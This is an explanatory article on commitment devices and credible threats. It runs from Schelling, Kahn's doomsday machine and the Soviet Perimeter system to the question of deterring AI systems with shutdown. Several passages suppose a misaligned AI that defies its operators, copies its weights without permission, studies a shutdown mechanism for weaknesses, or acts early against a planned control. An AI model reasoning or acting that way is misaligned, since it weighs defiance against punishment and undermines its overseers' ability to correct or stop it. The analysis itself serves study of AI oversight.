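# Commitment devices for punishing AI systems: automatic retaliation, dead-man's switches and shutdown laws

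## Why a threat to punish may not be believed

A commitment device is an arrangement people make in advance to remove a later choice, or attach a penalty to it, so that others believe their promise or threat. For example, a dieter might bet a friend a large sum that he will keep to his diet. Economists and military strategists developed the theory in the second half of the twentieth century, with wage bargaining, nuclear deterrence and economic policy in mind. It also bears on the newer question of whether people could restrain an AI system by threatening to shut it down or otherwise punish it if it defies them.

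A threat deters only if it is credible, meaning that the target expects the threatener to carry it out. The power to punish does not make a threat credible by itself, because punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off in some way. A target that knows this may reasonably expect the punisher to ignore the offence.

### A threat in two steps

Suppose an AI system can either comply with its operators' instructions or defy them, for instance by using computers without permission. If it defies them, the humans decide whether to shut it down, which would also deprive them of a service they rely on. The payoffs below are invented, and each party prefers a higher number.

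| What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI complies | 2 | 10 |
| The AI defies, the humans let it pass | 5 | 6 |
| The AI defies, the humans punish | 0 | 3 |

The way to solve such a game is to work backwards from the last decision. Once the AI has defied them, the humans get 6 if they let it pass and 3 if they punish it, so they let it pass. The AI can work this out beforehand, so it is choosing between 2 for complying and 5 for defying, and it defies. The humans may have announced that they would punish, and may have meant it, but the announcement doesn't change the payoffs. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* gives an everyday example with the same structure. A customer threatens to complain about poor service, but would get −1 from complaining and 1 from keeping quiet, so a company that reasons backwards can ignore the threat.

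The humans lose their second decision if a mechanism that nobody can stop shuts the AI down whenever it defies them. The AI then gets 2 if it complies and 0 if it defies them, so it complies, and the shutdown never happens. The humans get 10 instead of 6 because they lost an option.

The AI does not have to be certain of punishment to be deterred. If it puts the probability of punishment at p, defiance is worth 5(1 − p) to it on average, which is below 2 when p exceeds 0.6. The humans have to allow for the possibility that the AI defies them anyway, through error or disbelief. If that happens with probability q, the mechanism gives them 10 − 7q on average, which is more than 6 as long as q is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. This margin is wide only because the punishment is mild. If carrying it out left the humans with −90 instead of 3, the mechanism would be worth having only if q were below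 4 percent.

### The best plan and the later choice

Before the AI moves, the humans' best plan is to punish defiance, but once it has defied them, their best choice is to do nothing. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to act on it. The humans in the game have learned nothing new in the meantime, and their goals have not changed.

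The standard statement of the idea is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), best known for its application to central banks and inflation. They call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best one available, taking earlier decisions as given and assuming that policymakers will choose later policies in the same way. The best plan often fails this test. It takes into account how the government's later policy affects the public's earlier decision, since people decide based on the policy they expect. But once the public has decided, the government can no longer influence that decision and has no reason to consider it when choosing the policy. In the threat game, the AI's decision comes first and the punishment is the later policy, so the only reason to punish, which was to influence that decision, is gone by the time the punishment is due.

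Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses stand, it is worth building dams to protect them. People foresee the dams, so they build the houses. If the government could commit itself to building no dams, nobody would build there. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stresses that even a well-meaning and fully informed government has this problem, since it does not come from unforeseen shocks or from any conflict of aims between government and citizens.

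### Schelling on binding oneself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling defines a threat as a statement that one will do something in a given situation that one would plainly prefer not to do if the situation arose. If one would want to do it anyway, he suggests calling the statement a warning. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because calling them is in his interest. A warning only has to reach the other side, but a threat also needs some reason why the threatener would carry it out.

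In Schelling's account, a threat becomes believable when the person making it gives up some of their own freedom to act. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than that, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $19,000 would now cost him $24,000, and the seller, once shown the bet, must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling notes that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the commitment holds only if the third party refuses such offers.

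A commitment to punish deters the other side only if it learns of the commitment in time. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop gains the right of way only if the other driver realises that he cannot stop. If the message arrives late, or the target has already committed itself, the threatener has bound itself to an outcome that hurts it without deterring the target. Schelling notes that a target can exploit this by making itself hard to reach, or by being visibly unable to understand threats. This condition is demanding for an AI system, which would need to learn of the mechanism, believe that it works, and weigh the consequence when deciding what to do.

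A principal can also give up the decision by handing it to someone else. Schelling mentions insurance companies, debt collectors and sadists whom a ruler puts in charge of prisoners. Each has its own reasons to do what the principal would be reluctant to do. For instance, a motor insurer will sue over a small accident when a private driver would not bother, because the insurer's reputation in later accidents depends on suing.

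A machine can take the agent's place. Schelling imagines a small black box containing a roulette wheel. Every day until the Russians meet his demands, it has a stated chance of setting off total war, and he tells them that he cannot stop it. In a note he adds that such a tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, since an opponent then has less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve. The element of chance also makes the threat easier to believe. Nobody would believe a threat of certain and immediate mutual ruin, but a person might actually set a small daily risk going. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), the academy's summary of the work for which Schelling won his own prize, lists among his results that uncertain retaliation is more credible and more efficient than certain retaliation.

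Game theorists later formalized these ideas. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces part of the economist Reinhard Selten's work to Schelling's questions about how people commit themselves. In 1965, Selten refined the idea of equilibrium to exclude outcomes that rest on threats nobody would carry out. Solving the AI game backwards excluded the same kind of outcome.

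### Automatic, binding and visible

Writers on deterrence often fail to distinguish three properties of a commitment device. A device is automatic if it acts without a human decision, binding if its owner cannot cancel it or would lose something by doing so, and visible if the target knows of it and believes it will work. A device can have any one of these properties without the others.

A computer could be set to cut an AI system's power automatically one hour after it detects defiance, unless someone presses a cancel button. If pressing the button has no downside for the humans, they will press it, for the same reason that they let the offence pass in the original game. The button is an override, which lets people stop or reverse a punishment after its trigger, the condition that sets it off, has been met. People use an override at the moment Schelling describes, after a threat has failed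 and before anyone has carried it out, when both sides want to undo the commitment.

The insurer is the opposite case. Suing isn't automatic, since a person at the company decides each time, but the company loses a lot by backing down. How large the loss must be depends on the game. Suppose the humans facing the AI pledge to forfeit k whenever they let defiance pass. They then get 6 − k by doing nothing and 3 by punishing, so the pledge works only if k is greater than 3. If k is 2, they would still back down, the AI would still defy them, and they would end with 4 instead of the 6 they could have had without a pledge. Schelling finds the same threshold effect in a game of his own, where a commitment with too small a penalty only leaves the party that made it worse off.

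Making a commitment visible partly means giving evidence of it. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned that if the other side sent in tanks, "Our rockets will fly automatically." The blog Athenarium quotes the remark from Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Listeners could not tell from his words whether any rocket was automatic. Sincerity is not enough either, because nations have made threats in earnest and changed their minds when the moment came, as Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the same book.

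Stating a threat precisely helps make it both binding and visible. Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for judgment when the time comes, even if that makes the terms somewhat arbitrary, such as a penalty for carrying weapons instead of using them. For an AI system, a threat to punish any unauthorised copying of its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model and let whoever holds them run it) would leave less room for argument about what counts as a violation than a threat to punish disloyalty.

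### Punishment and containment

Shutting down an AI system can serve as punishment, which is threatened in order to deter, or as containment, which stops harm whether or not anyone was deterred. Schelling makes the same distinction for states in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*. A country with enough strength can disarm, confine or expel an enemy whatever the enemy wants or expects, while a threat of pain works only by influencing what the enemy chooses to do.

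A practical test is whether the measure would still be worth taking if the AI had never heard of it. Humans would want to cut off a system that was damaging a hospital's network, so they would need no commitment device to do it. In the game, if defiance left the humans with a payoff of 1 instead of 6, they would shut the AI down to get 3 without any mechanism, and telling the AI so would be a warning rather than a threat. Containment can also deter defiance. If good security cut the AI's payoff from defiance from 5 to 1, it would comply to get 2, and nobody would need to threaten it. The credibility problem is therefore sharpest for offences that are harmful but bearable, when living with the damage is easier than stopping the service.

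A threat to punish also works only if the AI minds being punished. The 0 in the table is for an AI whose goals would suffer if it were shut down. An AI that expected another copy to carry on its work might put the figure at 3, and it would then defy the humans even if punishment were certain. The threat also fails if the AI expects to lose just as much by complying, for example because its developer plans to retire it next month anyway. Schelling makes this point about nuclear threats, which deter only if they carry an implied promise to spare an enemy who complies.

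### The AI and the company behind it

A government that wants to punish misbehaviour by an AI system will usually find it easier to punish the company that runs it, because a company has money to lose and a court can fine it. Fines give the company a reason to test its systems carefully and to switch off a bad one early, but they affect the AI only through what the company does in response. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, may be indifferent to its developer's losses, so even a credible threat to fine the company may not deter the AI.

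Shutdown harms both, along with many others. If few people use the system, ending it does little harm. If it is widely used, the company loses revenue, customers lose a tool their work depends on, and the officials who ordered the shutdown have to answer to all of them. Most of the people harmed had no part in the offence. As reliance grows, the humans' payoff from punishing might fall from 3 to −5, and the forfeit needed to hold them to their threat would rise from 3 to 11.

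One reply is that humans have a reason to punish this AI system as a lesson to others they will face later. If that lesson were worth more to them than what they would lose from the shutdown, they would need no commitment device. But the punishment works as a lesson only if later systems learn of it and take it as evidence of how people will treat them. Schelling suggests making smaller threats, using foreign aid as an example. Ending all aid to a country would hurt both sides so obviously that the recipient may not take the threat seriously. A small cut for each small misuse is believable, and a few such cuts can establish the pattern. A comparable threat to an AI system would be to suspend one function of its service for a day.

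A shutdown also does more damage if people don't expect one. Businesses that are sure no government would ever switch off a major AI service have little reason to keep a substitute ready, and their lack of one makes switching it off harder still. Kydland and Prescott describe the same problem with houses on a flood plain, which people build when no law forbids it. A similar law for AI would require hospitals, banks and other heavy users to keep a working fallback, so that a shutdown would already be less damaging by the time anyone had to decide on one.

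## Herman Kahn's doomsday machine

One way to make a threat believable is to take the decision to carry it out away from people who would back down. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, took this idea to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer that would destroy the world if the Soviet Union attacked the United States. He did not want anyone to build it. Many people then thought nuclear war would be all-out and unstoppable once it began, and Kahn used the machine to show where that view led.

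### Szilard's bomb

Ten years earlier, the physicist Leo Szilard had described a way to kill everyone on earth in a radio discussion with Bethe, Brown and Seitz, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). A hydrogen bomb releases neutrons, and most elements become radioactive when they absorb them. If a bomb's makers chose a suitable element, the explosion would produce radioactive dust that would settle over the whole planet. Szilard calculated that 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be enough to kill everybody if the element stayed radioactive for about five years. Later writers called such a weapon a cobalt bomb, after the metal usually proposed for it, though Szilard named no element in the broadcast.

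Szilard thought the bomb could make a country invincible. A government that was losing a war could threaten to kill everyone unless its enemy stopped advancing, and he believed the enemy would have to stop. Brown asked whether any nation would really do this to avoid defeat. Szilard said he did not know, but doubted that anyone would risk ignoring the threat. If the penalty is large enough, even a small chance that the threat is genuine may deter an enemy. But the losing government would still have to decide whether to set off the bombs, and it could back down at the last moment.

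### The machine and its variants

Kahn's machine removes that last decision. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a book excerpt in Air Force Magazine, describes the design. For perhaps $10 billion, the United States builds a device that can destroy all human life and buries it thousands of feet underground, out of the enemy's reach. A computer monitors hundreds of sensors around the country and sets off the device if five nuclear bombs explode over the United States. Kahn called this the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack, coding errors aside. Most deterrents threaten a population, but this one would also certainly kill the leader who ordered the attack.

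The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the threat to lesser offences, from the invasion of an ally to minor provocations. The United States would write a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing every forbidden act, feed the computer world news, and announce that any violation would end the world. Kahn's article *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960) explains why this would go wrong. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. Each code would probably open by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine, so the codes would conflict. Many people would also regard building one as the worst provocation short of an attack. Even if only the United States had a machine and the Soviets believed in it, nobody could draw a useful and unambiguous line around every minor provocation, and the first disagreement about what the code meant would destroy the world.

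In the Homicide Pact Machine, which the article calls the Suicide Pact Machine, two countries each prepare to destroy the other and neither buys effective defences, so a failure of deterrence automatically kills both populations. Kahn considered this better than the Doomsday Machine for neutral countries and for humanity. Policymakers also seemed to prefer being killed by the enemy's weapons to being killed by their own. He still thought the arrangement dangerous, particularly because the United States had come very close to adopting it as official policy.

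### Six tests for a deterrent

Kahn lists six qualities that a deterrent should have. He thinks his machines would probably do better than any existing or proposed weapon on every one except controllability.

| A deterrent should be | Does the machine pass? | Kahn's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frightening | Yes | Nobody could devise anything more frightening |
| Inexorable | Yes | The enemy can hardly destroy it, it works simply, and no person can lose their resolve |
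| Persuasive | Yes | Even the most simple-minded can understand what it does |
| Cheap | Most likely | It costs little compared with current spending on weapons |
| Not prone to accident | Yes, relative to other weapons | It has few buttons, and engineers can see where trouble might arise |
| Controllable | No | A failure kills too many people, and nobody can intervene |

Kahn expected a doomsday machine to have fewer accidental or unauthorised firings than missile submarines or bombers on airborne alert, but still too many to accept, because a single one would kill everyone.

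Low cost also has a drawback. Kahn was reassured that the machine would be expensive to develop, because a large project would face searching questions before anyone approved it. That protection may have been weaker than he hoped, since the physicist W. H. Clark, according to Time magazine, thought that both superpowers could already build near-doomsday bombs that were disturbingly cheap and simple.

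Kahn's idea of "controllable" requires more than an off switch. He considers keeping the bomb but removing the computer, so that leaders would decide whether to use it. He concludes that this would still not be controllable enough, because no country would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. So an override would not have satisfied him unless the punishment was also much smaller. An override would also make the machine less inexorable, since retaliation would again depend on a person who could lose their nerve.

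Kahn rejected the machine mainly because of what would happen if deterrence failed. He thought the United States and its allies would reluctantly live with a remote risk of one or two hundred million deaths, but would hesitate to risk ten times as many, even for a more reliable deterrent. He believed most decision-makers would rather accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy a doomsday machine. In two years of briefings, he found that almost all senior officers and officials rejected it. The exceptions were mostly scientists and engineers, who he thought had overemphasised the single aim of making deterrence as effective as possible.

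He also thought that neither superpower would build one because both had too much to lose. He worried more about a desperate or ambitious country acquiring the means within one to three decades. A country in a crisis might wish it had such a machine but could not build one before the crisis ended.

Kahn did not believe any nation would build a doomsday machine without meaning to. In *Omnicide*, his former RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg argues that the United States and Russia both did. Their ordinary nuclear forces could set hundreds of cities on fire, and the smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. Scientists first described this effect, known as nuclear winter, in 1983, long after both countries had built their arsenals. If Ellsberg is right, the planners who relied on these weapons for deterrence did not know how severe a punishment they were threatening, or that it would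 fall on their own people too.

### The secret machine in Dr. Strangelove

Stanley Kubrick took the name and the idea from Kahn for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, the Soviet Union switches on a doomsday machine before telling anyone. A rogue American general then sends bombers to attack, and one of them gets through. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that a secret machine cannot deter anybody. The Soviet ambassador replies that the Premier loves surprises and that the government was going to announce the machine on Monday.

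The machine is automatic and binding, but the people it should deter don't yet know about it. Announcing it might not have been enough, because the general has lost his mind and acts without the president's permission. A threat that restrained the president might not have restrained the general. In *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, Smith compares Kubrick's machine with Perimeter, a real retaliation system that the Soviet Union put into operation about twenty years after the film.

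### The threat that leaves something to chance

*What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (Lindley, 2009), a set of notes on the film for teachers, describes two ways to make a suicidal threat believable. A government can make retaliation automatic, as Kahn's machine does, or it can create uncertainty about whether it will stay in control. Schelling developed the theory of the second method, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance".

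If a government says only that it may retaliate, it admits that the decision is still its own, and the enemy can guess that it will back down. Schelling's threat instead leaves the outcome partly to things neither side controls, such as an accident, a misread signal or confusion inside a government. A limited war in Europe, for example, could turn into an all-out war that neither side wanted. To create this risk, a government has to make the situation more dangerous, as someone does by rocking a boat that might tip over. Announcing the risk is not enough. Schelling calls deliberately creating such a risk brinkmanship, and compares it to standing on a slope where one might slip, rather than at the edge of a cliff where one can decide whether to jump.

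Schelling mentions threatening an enemy with a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. The following invented numbers show how this could work. An attacker gains 4 by seizing some territory and 0 by staying at home. The defender's position is worth 10 if no attack comes and 0 if it loses the territory. A war would subtract a further 100 from each side's total, and a milder sanction, such as a trade embargo, would subtract 5.

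| Response to an attack | Attacker's average payoff | Defender's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Certain sanction | −1 | −5 |
| 5 percent chance of war | −1 | −5 |
| Certain war | −96 | −100 |

The 5 percent chance of war deters the attacker as well as the certain sanction, since both turn a gain of 4 into a loss of 1. In general, the risk has to exceed the attacker's gain divided by the penalty, which here is 4/100, or 4 percent. Schelling shows that the best threat is only just above this minimum, because a larger one adds nothing if it succeeds and makes war more likely if it fails.

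Suppose that 10 percent of attacks go ahead anyway, because the attacker misunderstood the threat or could not stop its own forces. The defender then averages −1 if it threatens certain war, which is worse than the 0 it gets with no threat. It averages 8.5 if it threatens either a 5 percent chance of war or a certain sanction. With the sanction, the defender loses 5 every time deterrence fails, whereas with the 5 percent risk it loses nothing nineteen times out of twenty and 100 the other time. If deterrence failed fourteen times under the 5 percent risk, the chance that war had broken out would be slightly more than half.

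A sanction that is certain to be carried out is therefore usually the better choice, if one is available. Schelling's method is most useful when the only possible punishment is far too large and cannot be divided, because attaching a probability to it has much the same effect as making it smaller. The method doesn't answer Kahn's objection, though, because people who refuse to stake humanity on a machine may reasonably still refuse when the chance of destruction is one in twenty.

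Leaving retaliation to chance has two other advantages. A government that promises certain retaliation and then does nothing exposes its bluff, but if it creates a 5 percent risk of war and no war follows, the enemy learns little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. Chance also makes false alarms less dangerous. If a detector has a 2 percent chance of firing by mistake in a given year, a machine that always retaliates has a 2 percent chance of starting a war by accident that year, while one that retaliates 5 percent of the time has a 0.1 percent chance.

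All this assumes that the attacker weighs small risks by their expected harm. Such risks will not deter an attacker who ignores them. Schelling also did not want a country's whole nuclear force to be quick to fire. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he asked for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

### A machine aimed at an AI

A few people have proposed doomsday devices to deter AI systems. Kahn's concerns about the owners of such a machine apply here almost unchanged. A device that wrecked the world's data centres whenever it detected a misaligned AI might be frightening, cheap and hard to stop, but it would fail his test of controllability if one mistaken detection cut off hospitals and power grids.

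The device would also need a criminal code, with the same problem of drawing lines. Even a narrow rule against unauthorised copying of model weights has unclear cases, such as a routine backup by an engineer whose permission expired the day before. Many copies of one AI model can run at once, and a single defiant copy, like the rogue general, would make the threat fail even if it restrained most of them. Building the device might itself cause trouble, as Kahn expected it would between the superpowers, because an AI that learned of the project early would have a reason to act before it was finished.

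Kahn could assume that Soviet leaders feared their own destruction, but an AI may not fear its own. If it would lose less by being destroyed than it gains by defiance, even certain destruction would not deter it. Schelling allows for a similar case, in which a punishment that deters burglars who steal for money may not deter those who steal for fun. To deter such an AI, the doomsday machine would have to threaten to destroy something the AI's goals depend on, perhaps the computers it needs to pursue them. People depend on those computers too, so they would again be threatening themselves.

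The builders may also not know how much the AI minds the punishment. Suppose it gains 4 by defying them. If they believe it would lose 100 from the punishment, a risk of punishment just above 4 percent is enough to deter it. If it might lose only 10, they need a risk above 40 percent to be safe. If humans would also lose 100 from the punishment, the higher risk raises their average loss from each failure of deterrence from 4 to 40.

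## The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, is a Soviet command system for launching a nuclear counterattack after an enemy strike has killed the country's leaders. The Soviet military put it on duty in 1985. It is probably the closest any government has come to building Kahn's machine, although it would fire ordinary missiles at an enemy instead of destroying the world. Specialists still disagree about whether it can launch automatically or whether a few officers in a bunker make the final decision.

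### A strike on the leadership

Even with most of its missiles intact, a country can lose the ability to retaliate if nobody survives to order their launch. Strategists call an attack meant to achieve this a decapitation strike. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders particularly feared the Pershing II, an American missile that they thought could reach Moscow from Western Europe in six minutes. This account comes from *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper by Beudot that relies heavily on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

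The missile designer Viktor Surikov, interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, said that the leaders who really understood the matter did not believe Soviet missiles and communications could absorb a first strike and respond effectively. They could instead strike first when an American attack seemed imminent, or launch on warning, which means firing as soon as radars and satellites report incoming missiles. Launching on warning gives leaders only minutes to decide, and it starts a nuclear war if the warning is false.

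The leaders were not well suited to making that decision. A Soviet general recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he was asked to push a button during a 1972 exercise, and that he asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) retells the story. The leaders also could not be sure that their subordinates would obey. In exercises, many officers who received a launch order called headquarters to check it. According to Beudot, all but one of the officers either called to check or did nothing during one accidental alert.

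### From the switch to the launch

Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter in 1974. Published accounts differ in their details, but most of them describe roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. It does so, according to Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors look for the ground shock, light, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
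3. If they register an explosion, the system checks its links to the General Staff, the top military command. If a link still works and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because someone is still alive to give orders. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* quotes this step from a 2009 article in the magazine Wired.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a spherical concrete bunker deep underground.
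5. Command rockets take off from hardened silos or mobile launchers. For about half an hour they fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders, and the surviving missiles can fire without any action by their own crews.

The third step is a dead-man's switch, a mechanism that acts when an expected human signal stops. Perimeter would act on silence only if the leadership had switched it on and the sensors had registered an explosion. Requiring several conditions reduces the risk of a false alarm as long as they fail independently. Suppose that during a crisis the sensors have a 1 percent chance of reporting an explosion by mistake, and the links have a 2 percent chance of failing by accident. If the two faults are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 5,000. The risk is higher if one event can cause both. An accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Moscow, a possibility Slate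 raised in 2007, might destroy the links and set off the sensors.

### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested the command rocket system. The General Staff sent its message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow, which then ordered the launch of a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18, one of the heaviest Soviet missiles. The SS-18 left its silo in Kazakhstan about forty minutes after the first launch and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both missiles and saw nothing remarkable. Blair learned what the launches meant years later, from Russians who had designed and operated the system.

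The exercise showed that a radio order relayed by a rocket could launch a distant missile. It is weak evidence that a machine could make the decision to launch, because Blair says that people at the General Staff started the process and that neither the sensors nor a loss of contact played any part.

### How automatic was it?

Blair, a former American missile launch officer, gave the first public account of Perimeter in The New York Times in October 1993. He wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders died. A small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", but the rest was "totally automated". In a 2003 newspaper article quoted by Slate, he described "semi-automatic retaliation", in which the system gives one person inside a mountain in the Urals the authority and the means to launch the whole arsenal, but that person has to act for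 the launch to happen.

Hoffman's book also describes people making the final launch decision. Officers in the bunker go through a checklist, which Daily Kos (2009) reproduces: whether the switch is on, whether contact with the Kremlin and the commanders has stopped, and whether there is evidence of nuclear strikes. Soviet commanders had worried that such officers might have pangs of conscience, and pushed for a design that left the decision to computers, according to the Kirkus review of the book. Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would launch if the conditions were met. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had helped to build the system, was less sure. He asked what the point of launching would be if half the globe was already gone, and he saw the officers as a last chance to refuse.

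Yarynich was also a main source for Nicholas Thompson's Wired article. In an interview with KPBS (2009), Thompson described the final step in much the same way, with launch authority passing to "some junior official in a bunker".

The nuclear weapons analyst Pavel Podvig goes further, writing in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) that the Soviet Union never built an automatic doomsday machine and that Perimeter merely uses rockets to transmit launch orders when other communication lines have failed. He agrees that missiles could launch without their local crews, but he thinks Blair confused this with a computer deciding to retaliate. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement, since Blair's evidence is strongest on the automatic relay, which Podvig accepts.

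The rest comes from Soviet officials who contradict one another. Surikov told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and it "was never realized". But Korobushin himself had told Hines months earlier that the system existed. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said the military did deploy the trigger but would have activated it only in a crisis. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, took the interviews to mean that Perimeter may have been fully automatic.

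Podvig's best evidence is a 1985 Communist Party document in which Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's department for military industry, complains that nobody has paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". He probably would not have written this if the military had just put such a system into service. Belyakov was also writing at the time, while the officials were recalling events years later, and Surikov's interview survives only as a summary from Hines's notes. Most likely, then, machines detected the attack and relayed the order, and officers decided whether to send it. Someone may still have built an automatic trigger that Belyakov did not know about or did not consider adequate.

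Less is known about the system today, and it is unclear whether its last step has changed. Thompson said in 2009 that it was still in place, but not on hair-trigger alert and no longer central to Russian strategy. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* translates a later interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said that Russia had modernized it. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin told officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was. In the ordinary chain of command, Russia's highest political and military leaders decide on nuclear use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020).

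### A deterrent that nobody knew about

Perimeter could not deter the United States while American leaders knew nothing of it. George Shultz, who was secretary of state when the system went on duty, had not heard of it, and neither had the former CIA director James Woolsey. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009), quoting Wired, reports that even the chief Soviet arms negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, said nobody told him about it. American leaders had other reasons to fear Soviet retaliation, but Perimeter did not add to that fear. Hoffman recalled in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich considered the secrecy "utter stupidity" for this reason.

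Some in Moscow understood that an automatic system could deter an adversary only if the adversary knew about it. Belyakov's proposal for such a system included the words "with a notification to the adversary" in brackets.

Thompson's practical reason for the secrecy is that an enemy that knew of Perimeter would have a better chance of disabling or tricking it. Any commitment device faces this difficulty, because the target must learn enough to believe in the punishment but not enough to prevent it or fake its trigger. An AI system with access to the design of a shutdown mechanism might study it for weaknesses before deciding whether to treat it as a threat. The Soviet government could have announced that Perimeter existed while hiding its frequencies, codes and bunkers. Americans might have doubted the announcement, but a public test like the one in 1984 would have made it easier to believe.

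Yarynich thought the officers in the bunker might refuse to launch. That would not have ruined Perimeter's deterrent effect, because a threat as large as nuclear retaliation can deter even when it is uncertain.

### Restraint on the Soviet side

Thompson's other explanation for the secrecy is that Perimeter was meant to influence Soviet leaders, who already knew about it. Radar might mistake a flock of geese for a missile attack, and leaders who expected to die in ten minutes might launch at once for fear of losing the chance. If they trusted Perimeter to strike back after their deaths, they could switch it on and wait to see whether anything exploded. Thompson thought the system had made the world safer.

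As a hypothetical example, suppose a leader values retaliation against a real attack at 20 and puts the harm of launching on a false alarm at 80. If the attack is real with probability p and waiting would make retaliation impossible, launching at once is better when 20p exceeds 80(1 − p), or when p is above 80 percent. If the leader believes Perimeter has a 90 percent chance of retaliating, waiting loses an average of only 2 of the 20 when the attack is real, so launching at once is better only when p is above about 98 percent. If the leader gives Perimeter a 50 percent chance, the threshold is about 89 percent.

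The argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on what the enemy knows. Unlike the commitment devices in the earlier sections, Perimeter gives its owners more freedom at the moment of decision rather than less, because they can wait. Similarly, officials facing a possible AI emergency would have less reason to act on the first ambiguous alarm if they were confident that they could still cut off the system an hour later.

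There is less evidence that Perimeter restrained anyone. It could do so only if leaders trusted it, and officials like Surikov doubted that Soviet forces could respond after a first strike at all. A government that felt sure it could retaliate would also probably take its missiles off high alert. Yarynich spent years arguing for this, but when he died in 2012, both Russia and the United States could still launch within minutes of an order. Switching the system on also carries a risk, because it sends part of the launch codes down the chain of command at the most dangerous time. Blair wrote that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch somewhat less tempting, but it did not lead either country to give up the option.

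### Letters of last resort

Britain prepares for the same risk of decapitation with written instructions. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's nuclear missile submarines. The letter is kept in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The prime minister can reportedly order the commander to retaliate, order him not to, place the submarine under an ally's command, or leave the decision to him. When a prime minister leaves office, the letters are destroyed unopened.

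A letter does little to bind anyone, because the prime minister can replace it at any time while in office and it takes effect only if the submarine's crew carries it out. But unlike Perimeter, the arrangement is public, and only the instruction is secret. An enemy knows that a submarine will survive at sea and that it may have orders to fire. A prime minister unwilling to order a pointless massacre can write "do not retaliate" and still benefit from the threat, as long as the instruction stays secret.

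The letters also don't require sensors or a quick decision. The crew of a submarine that is hard to find can spend days listening for signs that their government has survived, whereas a missile in a silo may be destroyed within an hour. The extra time makes a false alarm less dangerous, although a commander who has lost radio contact could still wrongly conclude that the government has been destroyed.

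The United States relied on people too. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, it allowed some military commanders to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are close to Perimeter's, but the decision fell to a general rather than the officers in the bunker. The United States also kept a command post in the air and, as Thompson points out, made sure the Soviets knew about it.

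### An American dead hand

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States consider a more automatic system. They argue that new weapons are leaving presidents too little time to respond. A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive from Russia and about 15 from a submarine, but a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target within six. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with no warning. If an enemy believed it could strike before the president could respond, deterrence might fail.

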